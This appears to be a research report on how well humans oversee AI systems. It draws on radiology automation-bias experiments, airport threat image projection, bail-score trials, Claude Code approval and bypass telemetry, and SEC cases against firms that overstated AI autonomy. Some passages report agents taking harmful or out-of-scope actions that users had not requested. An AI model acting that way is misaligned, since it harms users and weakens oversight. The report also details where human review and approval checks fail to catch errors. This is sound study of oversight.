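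Even an expert may not be able to judge an approval prompt from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script to run without showing what the script would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

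### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

People can over-rely on a computer even when they aren't tired of responding to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Much of the best evidence comes from breast screening, where the reviewers are professionals and researchers can check their answers against biopsies or later scans.

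In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
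|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate, and even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. But the experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

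In *Automation bias in action*, a Nottingham study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers alone but only 39% with the AI. Readers therefore missed some of these cancers even without AI, but roughly twice as many when they used an AI that failed to mark them.

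The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it had put three marks on the image.

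The readers seem to have examined the AI's marks sceptically but looked less carefully where it marked nothing. Eye-tracking supports this only weakly: on the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for firms that ask staff to check only the cases their AI flags. A fraud team that investigates every alert may be very good at dismissing false ones and still never see the frauds that raised no alert.

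Experience sometimes gives reviewers much better protection against AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% of them unremarkable either way. Each group had only three readers, though, so one unusual reader could change the result.

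In all these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a working product should be, which may have made readers suspicious and helped them catch more errors. But readers have stronger reasons to look carefully in a clinic, with real patients, so the results could be biased either way.

### Professionals who ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found reviewers who trusted the AI too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some received no AI advice, some received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both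 and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning did not make them more selective. But they didn't follow either very much. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to accept a computer's recommendation algorithm aversion.

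Even so, the advice changed whom professionals chose. Those without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

The Centre's public summaries stress different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow advice from an unfair AI as from a fair one. Both statements are correct, but a reader who saw only the later one could easily conclude that reviewers usually do what the AI advises.

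The professionals overrode the AI very often but couldn't, or didn't, separate its good advice from its bad advice. The experiment also shows a limit of testing reviewers with planted errors. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so a manager who compares one man with one woman may be unable to see it, and planting a single bad file would not test whether reviewers catch it.

Radiologists in ordinary practice can be reluctant to act on an AI's flags too. In a Stockholm trial with about 55,000 women, an AI product read mammograms alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by a single radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' concern that readers agreed too often with the AI's mistaken flags and too seldom with its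 correct ones.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports use planted errors in daily work. As security officers search X-ray images of bags, a system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. The idea is older than airport screening, and *One year later*, a study of screener training, cites a 1964 discussion of radar monitors. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they find too few of the planted images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

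In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed a far larger dataset than those from the laboratory: almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at a European airport had seen over four years. About one bag in 34 contained a planted image. They found that an airport needs roughly 100 images per officer for a rough comparison of officers' performance, and more than 200 on average if the result could send someone for retraining. Anthropic's single error per person could therefore be used to measure the performance of a group of testers, but it provides almost no information about any individual tester.

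Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more planted images also found more real items, but officers overall caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Some of the planted images are too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked officers to rate 600 of them, and about a third looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Similarly, if a lender tested its clerks with a loan applicant aged 140, the clerks would score well, but the lender would still not know whether they notice a misread payslip.

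At the airport where officers rated these images, screeners caught 88% of planted images (the hit rate), over six times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Working conditions probably explain much of the gap. Searching for threats is the officers' main task, and they get immediate feedback. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that the EU limits them to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time. There is some evidence that breaks are necessary. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

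However, the X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study didn't detect explosives automatically, so these officers had no AI to agree with. The airport figures show that an organisation can measure and maintain its reviewers' attention, but not how well the same people would resist a confident wrong answer from an AI.

Planting threats also changes the behaviour it measures. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, so officers who see a weapon every few dozen bags are likely to search better than officers who never see one. Airports plant threats partly for this reason. But if a firm tests its reviewers for a month and then stops, they may not keep catching errors at the same rate.

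### Showing or hiding the recommendation at random

Researchers can measure how often an AI changes ordinary decisions by showing reviewers its recommendation in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the others. Planted errors don't show this, since a reviewer who agrees with the AI might have reached the same conclusion alone.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment estimates whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the score into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number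 was even.

The early data cover 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts from which these percentages come:

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge made the recommended decision in three-quarters of cases when shown the score and in 70% of cases without it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, likely range about 1.7 to 9.5) is the score's influence on agreement. Most of the agreement came from the judge and the formula independently reaching the same result, but an auditor with only the right-hand column would see all of it as the judge accepting recommendations.

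The last row helps reconcile this with the original finding by Imai and colleagues that the score had little overall effect. Judges demanded bail about equally often in both groups, but the score slightly changed which defendants they demanded it from. When the score recommended bail, judges imposed it in 52% of cases if they could see the recommendation and 43% if they couldn't.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the score automatically would generally have made them worse, mainly because the judge would have required bail from people who would have caused no trouble. So "decision support" seems to have been a fair description of the score's role in this court.

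The 5.6 points are a net figure. If the score had led the judge to switch to its recommendation in ten cases out of 100 and away from it in four, agreement would have risen by only six points even though 14 decisions changed. A judge who sees the score in half the cases might also learn to guess it in the rest, which would make its influence look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how judges' behaviour could distort such estimates.

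This design can't measure a catch rate, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. If the judge demands bail, the researchers never learn what the person would have done if released on a signature. They could compare the accuracy of the two groups only because chance had made the groups alike. Researchers have since run a randomised trial of the same score in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone.

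### What raised catch rates, and what didn't

If reviewers tire of prompts, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one way of doing so with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. (A third group relied on automatic review.)

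The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided every action separately (a difference of 20.1 percentage points). The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. At four rules each, the group had 35 members, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total. Of these, 148 went ahead, including 133 that people had personally approved.

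Yan compared complete designs, so the experiment doesn't show why the rules did worse. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already made the main decisions. The experiment also doesn't refute approval fatigue, because nobody saw close to the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did so badly. But it does show that a firm can cut its prompts by more than a third without getting better decisions on the rest.

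Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but a study in Milan found little benefit. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category and showed the ratings to six radiologists. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw the AI's rating first, and changed their own reading to match it in 33.9% when they had read the mammogram first. Each figure comes from 180 readings, so the difference has a margin of error of about ten points and a modest benefit is still possible.

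Pesapane, who led the study, still recommends the practice in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calling it the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. It also helps measurement, because the record shows each time a reviewer changed their mind after seeing the AI. But a correct first judgement may not determine the outcome. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases the trainees classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

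Explanations have a mixed record. In Milan, both error rates fell to about 17% when radiologists saw heatmaps of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. But they always used the heatmaps in the last round, after reading the same images twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study from 2023, tested explanations, as well as briefings meant to change radiologists' attitudes to AI, and neither made a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, 72% of the diagnoses were wrong too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites another experiment in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, both right and wrong.

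According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, which may account for some of these differences. A loan clerk can quickly check an explanation such as "income below £20,000, see payslip". A fluent paragraph about the applicant's general financial resilience gives the clerk nothing to check and may only make the recommendation more persuasive.

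The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Polish job centres created this obstacle by requiring counsellors to justify every change but not approvals. A firm could remove it by making both choices equally easy, or by asking for a short reason either way.

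Accountability is a popular remedy, but it has less direct evidence behind it. According to the same report, automation bias appears to vary with accountability. In an interview with RSNA, a radiology society, Dratsch suggested that people rely on AI less blindly if they feel responsible for their own decisions, but Dratsch's experiment did not test this. Airport officers are accountable for what they miss, but they also get feedback, training and short shifts, so we can't tell from their high hit rate how much accountability contributes.

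Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on what they are accountable for. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Cigna held its medical directors accountable for the number of cases they cleared, which it tracked on monthly scorecards.

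## What usage logs show and how they differ from people's accounts

Telemetry, the records software keeps of its own use, covers people's ordinary work, which experiments can only imitate. It seldom includes errors identified in advance, so it can't be used to measure what share of errors people catch, as experiments with planted errors can. But it can show how often people approve, refuse or stop an AI system's actions, in far more cases than an experiment could. Most of the detailed logs researchers have published concern programming agents, and many come from Anthropic, which collects data on its own products.

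### How long agents run and how often people stop them

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code partly by turn length, the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users joined and brought smaller jobs.

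Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so its turns get shorter even if nobody is supervising it more closely. A long turn doesn't prove that the user has left, either, because during a 45-minute turn they may be reading the agent's output the whole time or may be at lunch.

The study's other two measures reflect supervision more closely, but they seem to conflict. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when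 something goes wrong.

That explanation makes sense, but the figures may also reflect differences between people. All these users signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week.

The 9% interruption rate is also a weaker sign of active monitoring than it appears. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were correcting the agent or giving it missing technical context in only 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

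People who rarely interrupt an agent may still check its work carefully. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They relied mostly on reviewing the result, and one described approving "every single line". A count of interruptions would not include this review.

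### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The agent presents a plan before it starts work to describe what it intends to do, whereas a permission prompt concerns a single action.

Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, but some approvals are careless. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Plans give people more to disagree with because they contain choices about what to build and how. A user who rejects a plan may only be asking for an addition, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. It suggests that users have much more influence over plans than over individual actions, even though the permission prompt is the formal control.

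Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

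The user's overall share depends on how many planning and execution decisions a session contains. With ten of each, those averages would give the user 45% of all decisions. With five planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, the user's share would be 30%. A manager asked "Who makes the decisions?" could think of the plan and answer "our staff", although Claude made most of the decisions in the session. Some execution decisions are also important. For example, a user who approves a plan to tidy up a database may not have approved the command that deletes half of it.

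### Actions that never reach a prompt

The 97% covers only the actions that Claude Code asked about. Users bypassed permission checks from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer). As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

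Many of those rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear from the article whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. The share of active users who have granted such broad permissions is almost half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

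An invented example shows how little of an agent's work the approval rate can cover. Suppose a team runs 100 sessions of 100 actions each. It bypasses the checks in 25 sessions, and in the other 75 its standing rules cover 60% of the actions. The approval rate then covers only the remaining 3,000 of the 10,000 actions. Of the figures assumed here, only the 25% bypass rate comes from Anthropic.

| What happens to the action | Number of actions |
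|---|---|
| Runs in a session with the checks bypassed | 2,500 |
| Runs under a standing rule, without a prompt | 4,500 |
| User approves the prompt | 2,910 |
| User refuses the prompt | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The team approved 97% of the actions it was asked about, but 70% of all actions went ahead without anyone being asked, and people refused less than 1% of the total. If the team then wrote rules to automatically allow 1,500 harmless actions that it had been approving, it would refuse the same 90 actions, but out of 1,500 prompts instead of 3,000. Its approval rate would fall to 94%, which might look like greater vigilance even though nobody had examined anything more carefully.

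Approval rates will become harder to compare over time for the same reason. By default, an automatic check now replaces most approval prompts. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The remaining prompts will come disproportionately from sessions with suspicious actions, so users will probably refuse a larger share of them than they did when Claude Code asked about everything.

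Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with 1,053 testers, because users chose their own mode and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. Still, the result counts against treating the number of human approvals as a measure of safety.

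### Corrections after the agent has finished

Independent logs suggest that much of the oversight of programming agents happens after they have acted. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to record their work on public software projects. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of their prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

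Only about 59% of the code agents wrote survived into the versions developers saved to their projects, and people deleted most of the rest. Someone who approves 97 of 100 prompts may therefore still discard a third of the resulting code. An auditor who saw only the approval log would conclude that this person approves the agent's work without reviewing it.

This kind of oversight suits software because a developer can test code before releasing it and usually undo a bad change. It would work much less well for a bank's refund agent, because a clerk who reviews refunds at the end of the week can only try to recover money that has already gone. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own results, that in some fields checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

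Frequent objections don't guarantee that users catch serious errors. In 41% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. Users in those sessions pushed back about as often as users in other sessions, but a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in their code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. The projects and developers may also have differed, so the gap isn't a direct measure of poor review.

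One of the February study's main findings was that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in their logs, where the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Differences in users, dates or ways of recognising a question could explain this. *AgentLogs* (2026) warns that the *SWE-chat* sample leans towards successful work, because developers have to install a logging tool and save its records to the project.

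*AgentLogs* avoids that problem by including sessions that failed or whose changes the project never adopted. It links each of its 635,886 sessions to the proposed change and its later history, so researchers can follow some of the review that happens after the agent stops. Nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

### When a log finds a human in the loop

Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models. For these agents, the February study sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are individual actions such as running code or sending a message. Claude read the context of each call and judged that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

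Anthropic treats that figure as an upper bound. When its staff checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved in a call, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. One reason is that the text an agent processes often includes a person's words. If an agent moderates comments on a website, for example, people write the comments but don't supervise the agent.

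Anthropic's study doesn't give the size of this error in its main text. If one in ten of the calls that Claude classed as having human involvement had none, the true share with human involvement would be about 66%. If one in four had none, the share would be about 55%.

Even a perfect classifier would include rubber-stamped actions in the 73%, which is a bigger problem than classification errors. Counting them repeats the survey's mistake of measuring nominal control. A sample of a million observations makes the percentage more precise, but it doesn't make it a better measure of whether anybody would have stopped a bad action.

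Usage logs can also overstate autonomy, because a company may have staff check an agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't observe. For example, an agent that appears to act alone could be preparing letters that a lawyer reads before posting them.

Human involvement also varied with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where approving every step becomes impractical. The overall figure of 73% therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and almost half the sample was software engineering.

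The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small actions. An agent that edits files 10,000 times counts a thousand times as much as one that makes ten payments, though the payments may matter more. The UK survey of financial firms had the opposite problem, because its results didn't reflect how many decisions each agent made. A 73% share of actions therefore can't confirm or refute the survey's percentages of firms.

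### What 1,250 professionals told an interviewer

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) compared what people say about their use of AI with usage logs. Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each, including 1,000 from a general mix of occupations. In this general workforce group, 65% described AI's primary role in their work as augmentative (collaborating with them on a task) and 35% as automative (performing the task directly). But when Anthropic classified logged conversations with Claude, 47% were augmentation and 49% were automation.

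Anthropic lists several possible explanations for the difference, including that people exaggerate their own part in the work. The comparison can't establish this because the interviewees and the Claude users were different people. Anthropic found the interviewees through platforms for paid online tasks, and they may have used other companies' models for some of their work.

The two percentages also count different things, since the interviews produced a share of people, grouped by the main role AI played for each, and the logs produced a share of conversations. If 100 professionals each used AI collaboratively for 55% of their tasks, all 100 could correctly call its main role augmentative. The interview result would be 100% and the log result 55%.

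Conversations may also look more automated than the work is. If a teacher asks for a lesson plan, accepts the first reply, and then spends an hour rewriting it in a word processor, "collaboration" is the better description, but Anthropic's log shows only a completed task.

The size of the gap depends on the date of the logs as well. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, give the split at three points, which can be set against the 65%:

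| Logged conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Gap from the interviews' 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 9 points |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 18 points |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 13 points |

Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025 and compared them with the August logs, which happen to give the widest gap of the three. Using the November logs, which were closer to the publication date, would have made the gap about a quarter smaller. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features such as memory and file creation may have encouraged more collaborative use. The logs also come from Claude's chat service. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude mostly use it for automation, so including that traffic would also have changed the comparison.

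The interviews suggest more directly that general statements about control can be unreliable. All 125 creative professionals mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, yet many recalled AI driving creative decisions. One artist put the balance at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A survey that asked only whether artists stay in control might have missed that answer.

### Comparing people with their own records

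A paired study avoids much of this difficulty by comparing people's accounts with records of their own behaviour. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs as Oracles* for personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. They asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude to rank the roles in which they used AI. The participants then uploaded their chat histories, 140,834 messages in total, for a model to classify.

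There were eight roles, in four pairs. For example, a user who asks AI to plan the evening treats it as a decision-maker, while one who asks for options treats it as a strategist. This is much like the difference between an automated decision and decision support.

Decision-maker ranked third among AI's roles in participants' self-reports but first in their chat histories. The role in which AI sets out different considerations without judging between them ranked second in the self-reports and second to last in the histories. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role, while random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. One participant wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

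Classifier errors could explain some of the mismatch. The classifier agreed with each of two human experts on 72% to 74% of a test sample, so it would often have confused similar requests. The participants may also have understood the roles differently, although the researchers described them in plain language. But only a large and lopsided error would move a role from second place to second to last. The results were much the same when the researchers used only the past six months of messages, the period the participants had been asked about. After seeing their results, 92% of participants agreed the analysis was accurate, though people may readily accept a polished report about themselves.

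These people had no regulator to satisfy and no legal duty to avoid, but they still under-reported how often they asked AI to decide. A compliance manager could therefore give a wrong answer in good faith. The sample was small, though, and only 52 of the 139 people who qualified for the study finished it. The histories corrected participants' accounts of what they asked for, but couldn't show how often AI determined what they did. Someone may ask "Should I take the job?", read a confident yes and turn the job down.

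METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, has both measured and self-reported data on a different quantity, the time that AI saves. In its trial in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

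This is strong evidence that people can misjudge their own work with AI, even when the work is recent and they know the subject well. It is only indirect evidence about autonomy, because a developer who is wrong about speed may still remember correctly who made the decisions. Speed is also hard to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, whereas a clerk knows whether they opened a file.

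The 19% slowdown is out of date as an estimate of how AI affects developers' speed. METR began a second study in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

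The second study's records also had a problem, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. Better agents may therefore make it harder to assign a person's time, and perhaps their attention, to any one decision.

Paired studies like this are rare. When METR published a survey of 349 technical workers in May 2026, it knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had both survey and experimental results for the same people on the same measure (METR, 2026). Earlier research cited by Cheng and colleagues suggests the problem is general, since people estimate their use of both AI and social media poorly.

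METR's survey shows that wording affects answers even when the respondents stay the same. METR asked people in several ways how much value AI added to their work. Two of the questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but the results differed noticeably. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been better calibrated or have overcorrected.

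METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap and can cover things that logs don't record. It suggests asking managers how much value their staff gain from AI, since managers might be less biased than the staff themselves. That may be good advice for measuring productivity, but surveys of autonomy already have the problem that managers answer them instead of the people who review the outputs.

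### What the logs leave out

Each company's logs cover only its own tools. A lawyer might draft a contract with Claude, ask ChatGPT to check it for mistakes and then discuss it with a colleague, but Anthropic's logs would contain only the first step. Even within Claude Code, the study of planning and execution left out non-interactive use, where software starts the agent and no person takes part in the session. This use was a substantial share of activity, and probably the most autonomous part.

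Response times don't show whether a user was paying attention. In SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of records from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, people took a median of about 86 seconds to send their next message, but one reply in ten took more than roughly 15 minutes, and the longest gap was 31 days. The average was about 40 minutes because most of the waiting time came from sessions that somebody had left for over an hour.

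Privacy protections make such questions harder to settle. According to *AgentLogs*, TraceLab removes prompts and the agent's output before publishing its records, so nobody else can tell whether a quick reply was sensible. Anthropic keeps the content but can't inspect most of it by hand, and relies on Claude to classify it.

Those classifications need checking, and the easiest ones to check aren't always the most important. Separate records confirmed that code had changed in over 90% of the sessions that Anthropic's model labelled as creating or changing code. No such record exists of who made a decision, and Anthropic says its sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. A model can make large errors when it estimates something the transcript doesn't state. METR (2026) had a model read transcripts and estimate how long the work would have taken without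 AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, though some were further off.

Finally, a log can show that a user checked something but not whether the check could have found the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) combined automatic records with researchers' coding of what participants did in 71 cases where an agent's program had a hidden defect, such as faulty refund logic. In 23 cases the checks were generic: participants reran an existing example, or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. Some saw evidence that revealed the defect and still didn't correct it. Participants did better in a second round, apparently because they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better. They didn't check more often, so a count of checks would not have shown the improvement.

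## Companies that claimed more autonomy than they had

A firm that tells a regulator its staff make the decisions may be avoiding legal duties. A start-up looking for investors has an incentive to overstate its software's autonomy instead, because software that works alone can serve more customers without adding to the wage bill. In 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, brought two cases in which a company had credited AI with work that was mostly done by people.

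### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took orders at drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that the system completed at least 95% of orders without intervention.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), workers entered every order taken with the first version of Presto's own technology. The software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and the software then spoke the confirmation. From June 2023 Presto tested a more advanced version that could finish some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

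The 95% was the share of orders taken without help from the restaurant's own staff, and it ignored help from the workers abroad. In December 2023 Presto put the average on this measure at 85% for restaurants using its own technology. Most of them still had the first version, so a restaurant could report 85% "non-intervention" while people entered all of its orders. Presto's largest customer used another supplier's technology, and the SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help that technology needed.

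Presto's managers knew about the workers. In January 2022, one executive told another that accuracy could reach 95% or more "with humans". A year later, an executive objected that the company was giving investors a figure above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto told investors about its off-site workers in stages, after it found out that the SEC was investigating. It mentioned them in a filing in October 2023, and in a November filing it said that over 70% of orders needed them. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version of its system. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* contrasted the 70% with Presto's claim in August that its system took over 95% of orders without any human intervention. A financial analyst who followed the company told the SEC that, until the November filing, they had taken "non-intervention"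 to mean that no person was involved.

In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto not to break the rules again. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid nothing (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). The SEC took the company's poor finances and its cooperation into account. By then Presto had sold its assets to a group of investors and become Presto Phoenix, according to *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025).

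Even a human share of 100% doesn't mean people caught the AI's mistakes. The order describes workers entering food orders from the text on their screens. If the software transcribed "no onions" as "more onions", a worker who had only the text would have entered the wrong food order.

### Nate's automation rate

Nate was marketed as an app that could complete a purchase on any shopping website after a single tap. The evidence about Nate is weaker than that for Presto because it consists of allegations against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, who has pleaded not guilty.

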